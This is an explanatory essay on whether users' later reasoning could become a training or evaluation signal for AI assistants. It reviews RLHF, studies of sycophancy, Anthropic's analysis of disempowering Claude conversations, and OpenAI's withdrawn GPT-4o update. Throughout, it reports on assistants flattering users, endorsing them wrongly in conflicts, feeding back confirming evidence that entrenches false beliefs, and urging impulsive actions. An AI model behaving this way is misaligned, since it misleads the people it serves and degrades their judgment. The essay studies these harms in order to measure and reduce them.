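# Can long-term effects on users' reasoning become a training or evaluation signal?

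## How assistants learn from approval, and the proposal to use later effects

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. Companies build them in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the company trains the model to answer questions. Part of post-training relies on human approval. People mark the replies they like better, and the company adjusts the model to produce more replies of that kind. Some researchers now propose to judge assistants by how their users are doing weeks or months later. In one version of this proposal, researchers would study whether people who have used an assistant for a while judge new questions better or worse than they otherwise would have, and whether developers could use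 the findings to correct the approval signal or even replace it.

### From ratings to a trained assistant

Assistants usually learn from approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps.

The first step is to show the pretrained model many examples of questions with good answers. Without this step, the model only continues the text it receives. Lambert gave a pretrained model the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced the right name, followed by rambling text about governors, executive orders and calendar years. A model with full post-training answered the same prompt in two tidy sentences.

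In the second step, raters compare replies. A rater sees one prompt with two possible replies and picks the better one. Some companies let raters say how much better, on a scale of five or eight points, but training commonly keeps only which reply won. The developer then uses these choices to train a reward model, a second language model altered so that its output is a single number. The number has a precise meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, the probability that a rater picks A is

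P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training adjusts the scores until this formula gives high probability to the choices the raters made. If one reply scores one point higher than the other, raters should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score has no fixed zero and does not show that a reply is true. Lambert points out that the preferred reply is often just the less bad of the two, and both may be wrong.

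The third step trains the assistant itself. It writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant's internal parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average score − β × drift,

where drift measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from their starting point and β sets the price of moving. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and unchecked optimisation ends in replies that score well and help nobody. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that set the pattern for this recipe, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. The economy of the method lies in the reward model: once it exists, it can score any number of new replies without a person reading them.

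In most reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation and so affects later rewards. A program that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart earns a point for every moment the pole stays up, so a clumsy push loses it points later. In standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, one prompt and one reply make up the whole episode. The reply doesn't affect the next prompt, and its score arrives at once. Developers can treat a long conversation as a longer episode, but the rating normally applies to the final reply, and the calculation leaves out whatever happens to the user afterwards.

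The rater is often someone other than the user. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the comparison data for the most popular models, so the person who approves of a piece of advice may never experience its effects. "Per-turn approval" means a person's judgment of a single reply at the time of reading, whether that person is a paid rater choosing between two replies or a user pressing a thumbs-up button.

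### What else shapes an assistant in 2026

Laboratories train current assistants on more than approval. They also use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where a program confirms the result, and synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Written principles are another source of training. In the method that Anthropic calls constitutional AI, a language model compares two replies against a stated principle, and its choices replace a human rater's. Much of the appeal is the lower price. Lambert puts the cost of a single human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a comparison by a strong model at under a cent. A related technique gives the judging model a rubric, a list of criteria written for one particular prompt.

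The companies' own documents show the same mixture. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document, which sets out the values Anthropic intends for Claude, plays "a crucial role" in training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text alongside preference data for reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rewards replies for qualities including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour, and being liked by users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of them Anthropic researchers, still describe human feedback as central to post-training in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations. They add that most preference datasets capture what people want in the short term.

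A company that dislikes flattery can write a principle against it and train on that principle immediately, without following users for a month. This is a serious alternative to any scheme based on later effects, and it costs much less. But principles, rubrics and answer checks all score the reply and include no observations of the person who received it. A rule such as "challenge the user when the evidence is weak" rests on a guess about what helps people think, and that guess could be wrong for some or all users. Measuring users later would at least test the guess.

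### Training on a score, or only comparing models with it

Developers can use the same measurement as a training signal or an evaluation signal. A training signal is a score that directly changes an assistant's behaviour during training, while an evaluation signal is a score that people use to compare or approve finished models, without training on it.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT have served as both. For its update of GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks, which made them a training signal. Before release the company also gave the updated model to a small share of users and looked at their clicks, their choices between paired replies and their usage patterns. There the clicks were an evaluation signal. (OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, agreeing with and praising users beyond what the facts warranted.)

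Training on long-term effects requires many scores, each tied to particular replies, because the algorithm works by making specific replies more or less likely. Evaluation requires far less, because it can compare whole versions of an assistant. For example, a company could randomly assign users to one of two versions, test everyone's judgment three months later, and compare the averages. This would show which version left people better off, but not which replies were responsible.

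The distinction between training and evaluation signals is slightly blurred. Lambert describes leading laboratories as steadily improving their models against a few favoured evaluations. A team that builds ten candidate models and releases the one with the best score has also optimised for that score, even if no training run used it. But picking one model out of ten optimises for the score far less strongly than a training run in which the score drives every update.

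### The proposal for a mode judged by later outcomes

The fullest recent statement of the idea is *Position*, a position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning. In it, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that providers should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that they optimise and evaluate for long-term well-being. They accept approval as a target for summarising, coding or looking things up, where a person can tell at once whether the result is good. They are concerned about advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions, where a pleasant answer and a useful one often differ. Users of this mode pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant gives brief reasons when it pushes back, and the user can overrule it.

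The proposal is to ask consenting users follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Providers would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only where the measures had proved valid.

The proposal describes three kinds of training signal and uses one example to illustrate them all. A user keeps asking an assistant whether a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour means anything. A comforting reply gets the higher rating every time, and no single reply is wrong. Over several weeks, though, the comfort can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, and ratings of single turns won't capture this delay.

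The easiest signal to collect is a set of markers that a judge can score on a single reply. The judge checks whether the reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty instead of resolving it too early, invites the user to see the other person's side, and keeps sympathy separate from endorsement. Psychological research links such features to well-being, but Anderson and colleagues accept that someone must still check them against the outcomes that matter.

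A more expensive option is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome for the user from part of a conversation. Its predictions would provide scores along the way, long before the real outcome is known. This helps with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier replies caused a later result. Developers would still have to specify beforehand what counts as a good outcome.

The most demanding signal to collect is a direct comparison of whole trajectories. Developers would gather conversations along with their later outcomes, and train the assistant towards those that ended in greater clarity or less regret. This avoids apportioning credit among single replies, but developers would have to wait for the outcomes to appear. The paper also does not discuss the problem that no one lives through both trajectories, whereas one rater can read both replies in an ordinary comparison.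 The trajectories being compared therefore come from different people, or from different periods of one person's life, and the difference in outcome may have little to do with the assistant.

The comparison slightly understates what the two easier signals require. Markers need later outcomes for validation, and a predictive model needs them for training. All three signals therefore depend on real follow-ups, and they differ mainly in how many they need and how often they need new ones.

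Anderson and colleagues answer several objections, including worries about paternalism and privacy. Another is that training may not need to change, because providers could instead change the product around the model, for example by adding a role menu or a prompt to take a break. They reply that such additions would constantly work against a model whose training favours approval. That is plausible, but the paper presents an argument and reports no trained system, so how much product changes alone would help remains an open empirical question.

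### Narrowing the target to reasoning

Well-being is a broad target. The paper's examples of long-term outcomes include less regret, progress towards goals, better self-control, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Of these, only more accurate beliefs are closely related to reasoning.

Restricting the target to how well people reason makes some things easier. Researchers can often check whether a judgment about a factual question is right, whereas questionnaires about life satisfaction record how people feel about their lives. People who disagree about the good life can also mostly agree that it is better not to be mistaken, though "better judgment" still needs a precise definition.

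The restriction also has drawbacks. Regret becomes an unreliable measure, because users may regret a well-reasoned decision that turned out badly or be satisfied with a foolish one that turned out well. Accurate beliefs are not enough either, since a user may hold a true belief only because the assistant supplied it, and be no better at answering the next question. The narrower target also means reconsidering the tasks that Anderson and colleagues were content to leave to approval. For example, a student whose assistant writes flawless code has every reason to press thumbs-up, but may understand less programming at the end of term than at the start.

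With the target in place, the case for using later judgment as a signal comes down to an argument with four premises.

1. Per-turn approval and later judgment come apart: some replies that people rate highly leave them judging worse, or some that they dislike leave them judging better.
2. Researchers can measure later judgment and trace changes in it to the assistant.
3. Developers can turn a result that arrives late into a signal they can use.
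4. Optimising that signal does not spoil it as a measure, and does not harm the user.

If all four hold, developers have good reason to train assistants on later judgment, at least as a correction to approval. If the first fails, training on later judgment is pointless, because approval already gives the same information with much less effort.

Evaluation requires less than training does. It still needs the first two premises in full, but a comparison between groups of users does not have to assign credit to single replies, and it puts only mild optimization pressure on the measure. It mainly needs the part of the third premise that says results come in time to matter. Even that can be hard to achieve. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, roughly one every ten weeks, so a three-month follow-up could easily describe a version that users no longer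 have.

Training needs all four, and the fourth is the most dangerous to get wrong. Using a measure that is too noisy or too slow wastes money. But if an assistant can raise the measure by changing its users in the wrong way, training on it would harm the people it was supposed to help.

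## Evidence that approval and good judgment come apart

A direct test of the first premise would measure both how much people liked a reply and how good their judgment was afterwards. Few studies measure both in the same people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

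### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues study a broad kind of sycophancy, in which an assistant endorses what users have done, whether or not they have made a factual claim. They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had voted against the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes an example in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The top human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home.

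In two of the experiments, about 800 people each imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. One also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with an endorsing or a critical chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

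| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants liked the endorsing reply better, and it left them surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the endorsing one.

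A warm tone did not change how much the reply swayed people. Participants rated the same text lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Training a model to avoid gushing language would probably leave most of this effect in place.

The experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as mild endorsement. The gap could therefore exist because endorsement made people complacent, because criticism made them think again, or both. This hardly matters for the premise, since the better-liked reply goes with the worse judgment whichever explanation is right.

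More importantly, whether participants' judgment got worse depends on who was actually at fault. The Reddit vote offers some evidence of this for the imagined quarrels, but there is no verdict on people's own conflicts, and some of those participants may have been right to feel surer. Participants also answered straight after a single exchange, so longer studies, such as a three-week experiment on sycophancy, are needed to test whether the effect lasts.

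### Confidence without progress

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a puzzle with a known answer, which removes doubt about who was right. They adapted it from one that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6, guess the hidden rule behind them, and then see more examples. In this version, the rule was "three even numbers". A natural first guess is narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", and examples like 8-10-12 fit both rules.

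Their theoretical argument doesn't assume that people are vain or lazy. Take a perfectly rational player who gives each possible rule h a probability p(h). The player names a guess, choosing each rule as often as its probability suggests. If the chatbot ignores the guess and draws examples from the true rule, the player's beliefs move towards the truth. Suppose instead that the chatbot draws an example d that fits the guess, and the player takes it for independent evidence. By Bayes' rule,

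new belief in h = p(d|h) × p(h) / S,

where S is the sum of p(d|h′) × p(h′) over all the rules h′. To get the average new belief, weight each possible example by how often it turns up. The chatbot draws the example from the guess, and the guess comes from the player's beliefs, so example d turns up with probability S. The two S's cancel, and what remains adds up to p(h). On average the player's belief in every rule stays where it began, however long the conversation goes on.

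Individual players still change for the worse. If 100 players all think "going up by two" is 70% likely and "any even numbers" is 30% likely, about 70 will name the first rule and 30 the second. The chatbot then keeps giving each player examples of the rule they named. At the end the split is still 70 to 30, but every player is close to certain of the rule they named.

Batista and Griffiths then ran the game with 557 people and GPT-5.1, over three rounds. When the chatbot showed random even-number sequences, 29.5% of players found the rule, compared with 5.9% when the chatbot was unmodified. Average confidence, on a 100-point scale, fell by 57 points in the random group and rose by 5 in the unmodified one. Results were similar to the unmodified group's when the chatbot was instructed to fit its examples to the player's guess, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points.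 Most players in the random group also failed to find the rule, but they had stopped believing their wrong answers.

Some of the comparisons are weak. More players found the rule when the chatbot contradicted their guesses (14.1%) than when it confirmed them (8.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Dropout rates also differed. In the random group, 16% left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Counting every dropout as a failure would shrink the large gap in how often the random and unmodified groups found the rule, but not eliminate it.

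The bigger limitation for the premise is that Batista and Griffiths report no ratings of the chatbots, so their results cover judgment but not approval. They also leave open whether approval training causes the behaviour, since a model may interpret a stated guess as a request for examples of it. The discovery rate was 11.8% with a chatbot that was told to praise players but not which examples to choose, no lower than with the unmodified version. This fits the finding on tone. The selection of evidence seems to have caused the harm, and users can't use a thumbs-up button to report evidence they never saw.

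### How people rate real conversations

Experiments like these can't show how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a delusion.
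- Value judgment distortion potential: the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, or whether someone is a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, for example by sending Claude's messages to a partner word for word.

Another Claude model graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases made up about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases made up between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development. These figures are rough, because the model's grades were checked against a loose standard: more than 95% fell within one level of a human's grade on a four-level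 scale.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of 563,612 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the clicks were thumbs-up. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three kinds. This pattern held across subject areas, so it isn't only because users rate relationship advice more generously than code.

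Timing may explain up to about four percentage points of the difference. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. A disproportionate share of these conversations therefore comes from months when users gave higher ratings overall.

In a smaller group of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted on Claude's advice. Where people had acted and regretted it, ratings fell well below the baseline, partly because graders identified these cases by looking for signs that included expressions of regret. But people who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above the baseline. They seem not to have noticed anything wrong, and they would probably say yes if a follow-up survey asked whether the assistant had helped,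 so a developer would have to test what they believe to detect the problem.

### What a reward model learns from approval

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model. The company had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers began with 3,600 invented conversations, each ending in a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a plea to confirm a suspicion. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew such replies from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and a grading model marked the ones that supported disempowerment. In the test, called best-of-N, the reward model scores N replies to a prompt and selects the highest-scoring one. If it favoured disempowering replies, it would select them more often as N grew.

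The share of such replies barely changed. The reward model therefore scored them less favourably than users' clicks would suggest, which counts against the simplest version of the worry. But a developer who relied on this score alone would leave the problem about the same size.

One published example shows how hard it is to judge whether a reply is disempowering. A user with a report due, who hasn't eaten and can't concentrate, asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to eat, take a short break and work for 45 minutes. The other offers nearly the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The reward model gave the first 0.838 and the second −0.139. If the usual formula for reward models applies, raters would choose the first about 73% of the time. The grader marked the first as supporting disempowerment, though it's hard to see how telling a hungry person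 to eat does harm. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was noisy. It sometimes labeled replies with identical advice differently, either only because one added a phrase such as "you know best" or for no visible reason.

### The GPT-4o update

Clicks influenced training more directly in the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead.

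OpenAI's second account, three days later, was more specific. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said the clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

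Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to release the new version. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. Within two days of completing the rollout, it had concluded that the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began the full rollback the next day. The company later wrote that the model had flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

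The episode is at best suggestive evidence that approval and good judgment diverge, because OpenAI didn't measure anyone's judgment. It also didn't publish a comparison that removed only the click reward, so how much that reward contributed to the problem is unknown. User feedback was among the signals the company was monitoring over the weekend when it recognised the problem, so what users report after release can help correct what their earlier ratings missed. The promised remedy also has a weakness, since measuring even long-term satisfaction would not have identified the Claude users who were pleased with their false beliefs.

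### Willing deference and noisy clicks

Users who give these replies a thumbs-up may be knowingly choosing to defer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect a lasting human wish to do so. Anthropic's summary describes users who ask "what should I do?" and voluntarily hand over their judgment, with Claude going along. Patients often defer to doctors, usually for good reason. On this reading, the tired person with the report wanted someone else to decide, got that, and was right to be pleased.

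That explains much of the action category well, but it works less well for beliefs. Someone who brings an assistant a suspicion and asks "am I crazy?" presumably wants to know. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They thought they had received an impartial opinion, so we can't treat their preference for the chatbot as an informed choice to be agreed with.

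A more serious problem with the Claude data is that conversations with the potential to harm users may not have harmed them. Signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, and signs of a regretted action in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues reasonably treat these as lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. But the researchers saw only single conversations and didn't follow users over time. Someone whose suspicion Claude confirmed may have talked to a friend the next day and dropped it. The thumbs data show that people like a type of exchange that could mislead them, but not that it did.

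Clicks are also a poor record of what people think, partly because users choose when to click and are more likely to do so when a conversation was unusually good or bad. The graders considered the whole conversation up to the rated message, so nobody can tell which reply earned the thumbs-up, or how the same user would have rated a different one. The monthly approval rate may have risen 11 points because Claude improved, or because a different group of people started clicking. Enough data will average out this kind of random error, but it won't remove a consistent bias towards agreeable replies, and a larger sample will only make a developer more confident in the biased result.

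### Where users can check the answer

The case for using approval as a signal is strongest in technical work. Software development accounts for about 40% of Claude conversations but very little of the disempowerment potential. If a program crashes, the user finds out within minutes and has reason to click thumbs-down. Similarly, users who regretted messages they had sent to partners and relatives gave lower ratings once they had seen the consequences.

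How well approval works depends on whether users can verify a reply by the time they rate it, not on whether the question is about facts or feelings. The number puzzle had a definite answer, but players still grew more confident in wrong ones because they couldn't check them within the conversation. Users who ask about a drug interaction or a tax rule can be just as unable to check the reply.

The first premise therefore has good support for advice on personal conflicts, at least over the minutes the experiments covered, and some support for beliefs that users ask an assistant to confirm. It has little support for working code or quick lookups, where approval is a reasonable guide to whether the reply was right. None of these researchers tested whether users who approved of a reply could handle the next such task alone.

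## What counts as better reasoning in a user

Before researchers can test whether users handle the next task well, they have to decide what "well" means. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a herbal supplement lowers blood pressure, and keeps asking it health questions for three months. At least seven things could have improved by then:

- True beliefs: the user is right about the supplement.
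- Unaided judgment: the user can assess a new health claim without the assistant.
- Assisted judgment: the user assesses new claims well while the assistant is available.
- Calibration: the user's confidence matches how often they are right.
- Appropriate reliance: the user follows the assistant when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.
- Reasoning dispositions: the user looks for evidence against a favoured view, which psychologists call actively open-minded thinking, or readily admits that a belief could be mistaken, which they call intellectual humility.
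- Endorsed decisions: the user looks back on the decision to take the supplement, or not to, and still stands by it.

Most people would welcome all seven. But an assistant can improve one while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse, so developers have to say which one they are measuring.

### Correcting one belief

True beliefs are the easiest target to reach because the assistant can supply them. They also matter in their own right, since someone who stops buying a useless supplement is better off even if they learned nothing general from the conversation. Sharma and colleagues count an inaccurate belief as a loss of power over one's own situation.

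*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) cites evidence that conversations with language models durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. To find out whether people who give up one false belief also get better at spotting others, researchers have to test them on claims that never came up in the conversations. The test also has to include true claims, or people could pass by rejecting everything. A month-long study of misinformation tested people on new material.

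An evaluation that scores assistants only on how well users handle new questions would give no credit to an assistant that corrected dangerous beliefs without improving users' reasoning. Developers who care about those beliefs would need to measure them separately.

### Confidence and knowledge

The usual way to score judgments that come with a stated confidence is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Let p be the probability that someone gives to an answer, and let o be 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. Then

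Brier score = average of (p − o)².

Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Here are three people who each answer ten yes-or-no questions:

| Confidence in every answer | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 6 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 8 | 0.16 |

In the top row, each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong answer adds 0.8² = 0.64. Six right answers and four wrong ones total 2.8, or 0.28 per question.

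When someone states the same confidence every time, the score splits into two parts:

(confidence − share right)² + share right × (1 − share right).

For the overconfident person in the top row, this is 0.04 + 0.24. If they lower their confidence to 60%, the 0.04 disappears but the 0.24 stays, because they know no more than before. If they learn enough to get eight right, the 0.04 also disappears, and the 0.24 falls to 0.16. Better calibration and better knowledge both lower the score, but they are different gains. An assistant could achieve the smaller one, calibration, just by teaching people to hedge. Someone who answers "50%" to everything scores 0.25, which is better than the overconfident person's 0.28, even though those answers are useless.

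People can also improve by learning which of their answers to trust. Suppose someone still gets six right, but is certain about two answers, both correct, and says 50% for the other eight, four of which are correct. The score is 0.20. This person has as many right answers as the one who said 60% throughout and is equally well calibrated, but knows which eight questions to look up.

Squaring the gap rewards people for stating the probability they actually believe. If someone believes an answer has probability p of being right and states q, their expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p. If the score were the plain gap, people would do best by claiming certainty about anything they thought more likely than not.

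Experiments show that calibration and performance do not always improve together. De Jong describes a study in which language models improved people's performance on a task but left them overconfident about their own accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reports that after a tutorial on logical reasoning, people judged their own performance more accurately but did about as well as before when the AI was unreliable.

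### Being right by deferring

A user's score with an assistant can rise a lot without any change in the user's own reasoning. Suppose a person would get 60 of 100 questions right alone, an assistant gets 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 54 questions, only the assistant on 36, only the person on 6, and neither on 4. A person who ignores the assistant scores 60, and one who copies every answer scores 90. A person who always knew which of the two to believe would score 96.

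Copying thus gains 30 of the 36 available points. If developers looked only at the assisted score, they could barely tell someone who copies everything from someone with perfect judgment about when to copy. The problem grows as assistants improve. With an assistant that got only 70 right, copying would score 70 and perfect judgment 88, a gap of 18 points instead of 6.

Sharma and colleagues argue that deference isn't harmful in itself, and give the example of children who follow their parents' guidance. In their view, it does harm when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit the person's values. A user who defers because they have good reason to think the assistant reliable may be reasoning well. But deferring gives them the wrong answer on the six questions where they were right and the assistant was wrong, and they may not notice if a new version does worse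 on the kind of question they ask.

Measuring this requires two rates, which Liu takes from earlier research. The first is how often a person switches to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often a person keeps the right answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always copies the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never listens to it scores the reverse.

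Developers need both rates because people who do well on one can do badly on the other. Liu reanalysed data from 1,074 people in five public studies and found that, in a task about art, participants who better resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. People can also do badly on both. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students were among those most likely to follow the AI when it was wrong and to keep their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. Asking users how much they trust the assistant would not reveal this.

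To calculate these rates, researchers need the answer the person gave before seeing the advice. Ordinary chat logs rarely contain one, so a developer would have to ask users to answer first, at least for some questions.

### The navigator who no longer uses the stars

Some losses of skill hardly matter. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who gains GPS but loses the ability to navigate by the stars. They call this deskilling, but don't think it leaves the navigator with less power over their situation. In their view, a lost skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values, or to act on those values.

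A navigator who relies on GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars fails a test of unaided judgment but passes a test of assisted judgment. Which test matters more depends on how likely the tool is to be missing when it is needed, and on what happens then. A weekend sailor with a spare receiver and a paper chart can probably do without celestial navigation, but a naval officer whose enemy can jam the signal still needs it.

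*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) takes the same view of AI in general. It argues that people who have to supervise a system, challenge it or take over from it need to keep the relevant abilities, while others can let them go. It doesn't treat independence as a goal in itself. It calls reliance on AI "governable dependence" when people can observe it, it suits their role, and it leaves them with the abilities they still need.

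A sailor who doesn't know celestial navigation can still check a GPS position against the coastline, but someone who can no longer tell a good argument from a bad one has little to check the assistant's argument against, except perhaps another assistant. Relying on an assistant well therefore requires some unaided judgment. It doesn't require every mental skill, since people who have forgotten how to do long division can still notice that a bill is ten times too high.

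Low scores without the tool also don't prove that using it did any damage. The person may simply be missing something useful, as anyone would be who had to write without a dictionary. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore define the lasting effect of AI use, which they call a residual effect, as a comparison between two histories:

residual effect = state after one history of use − state after an alternative history.

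The user's "state" includes separate qualities such as competence, problem-solving strategy, readiness to rely on AI, self-monitoring, acquired biases and sense of control. Researchers also have to say how long after the interaction they measured it. The alternative can be no AI or another version of the same assistant, and a developer would usually care about the comparison between versions. In practice, researchers estimate the average difference between groups of similar people.

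### What the medical students learned

Researchers have seen the same people pick up both correct guidance and mistakes from an AI. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) asked 86 medical students to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue. Each image contained 2,500 cells, coloured dark pink or light yellow, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Every student first practised the rule and had to get at least five out of six images right.

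Half the students then classified 60 images with advice from a simulated AI, and the other half worked alone. The AI was right on 50 images and wrong on all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Neither group found out whether its answers were correct. Afterwards, both groups classified 25 new images without any AI. Five of these had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no correct answer.

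| | Had AI advice | Worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 40/60 images, first phase | 35% | 1% |
| Errors on 40/60 images, later without AI | 26% | 1% |
| Errors on other images with a correct answer, later without AI | 0% | 2% |
| Picked the category the AI had wrongly favoured, on 50/50 images | 76% | 39% |

The control group's results show that the images were easy. The students who had used the AI also knew the rule, but many seem to have picked up a different rule from its advice. In the version of the task where mostly dark cells meant disease, the AI behaved as though 40% dark cells were enough to indicate disease. A student who adopted that threshold would misjudge the 40/60 images and become slightly more reliable on the 60/40 ones, which did show disease.

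Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that this one shifted threshold could explain both the new errors and the small improvement elsewhere. On that reading, the students learned a single rule that helped on some images and hurt on others. The evidence for the harm is also much stronger than for the benefit. The improvement was about two percentage points in a task that nearly everyone already did well, and the statistical tests treated answers from the same student as if they were independent.

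The task was simple and the disease invented, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real diagnosis. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) had already found the same effect in three experiments, in which people went on making an AI's errors after it stopped advising them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings reduce the problem.

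The students also rated the AI afterwards. Among those who had used it, students who made more errors on the 40/60 images without the AI rated it as more helpful, with a correlation of 0.63, and also as more accurate. This doesn't show that approval caused the errors, because students who followed the advice closely would naturally both find it useful and absorb its mistakes. They were also rating the AI as a whole, not single replies. But a developer who relied on these ratings would have concluded that the AI was more helpful to the students who later made more errors without it.

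### Decisions that people stand by

Many decisions, such as whether to leave a job or forgive a friend, have no correct answer that a researcher could look up. Researchers could instead ask people later whether they still endorse what they did. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who regretted sending messages drafted by Claude made comments such as "it wasn't me", although no factual test would have found anything wrong with the messages.

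A person's later endorsement of a choice indicates whether it fitted their values but, like regret, is a poor guide to how well they reasoned. People who do better on Adult Decision-Making Competence, a test of decision skills, score only slightly lower on a regret questionnaire (a correlation of −0.14). Someone whom an assistant has thoroughly persuaded may also endorse the choice later, even if the persuasion was unfair. A lack of endorsement is therefore more useful as a warning sign than endorsement is as proof of good judgment.

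### Tests that already exist

Psychologists have several established tests of unaided judgment and calibration that developers could build on. However, they designed most of these tests to compare people with each other, while developers need to detect change over time.

Forecasting questions ask for the probability of a future event, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. Researchers score the answers with the Brier score once the result is known. Nobody can look up the answer when the question is asked, and new questions are always available, so people can't pass by remembering the last test. However, the results take time to arrive, and luck affects the scores. In the earlier example, the person who was right 80% of the time beat the one who was right 60% of the time by 0.08, when both were well calibrated. With only ten questions each, chance alone often produces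 a gap of that size. With a hundred it rarely would, but few users will answer a hundred forecasting questions for an evaluation. Scores also reflect how much people follow the news and how long they spend on each question.

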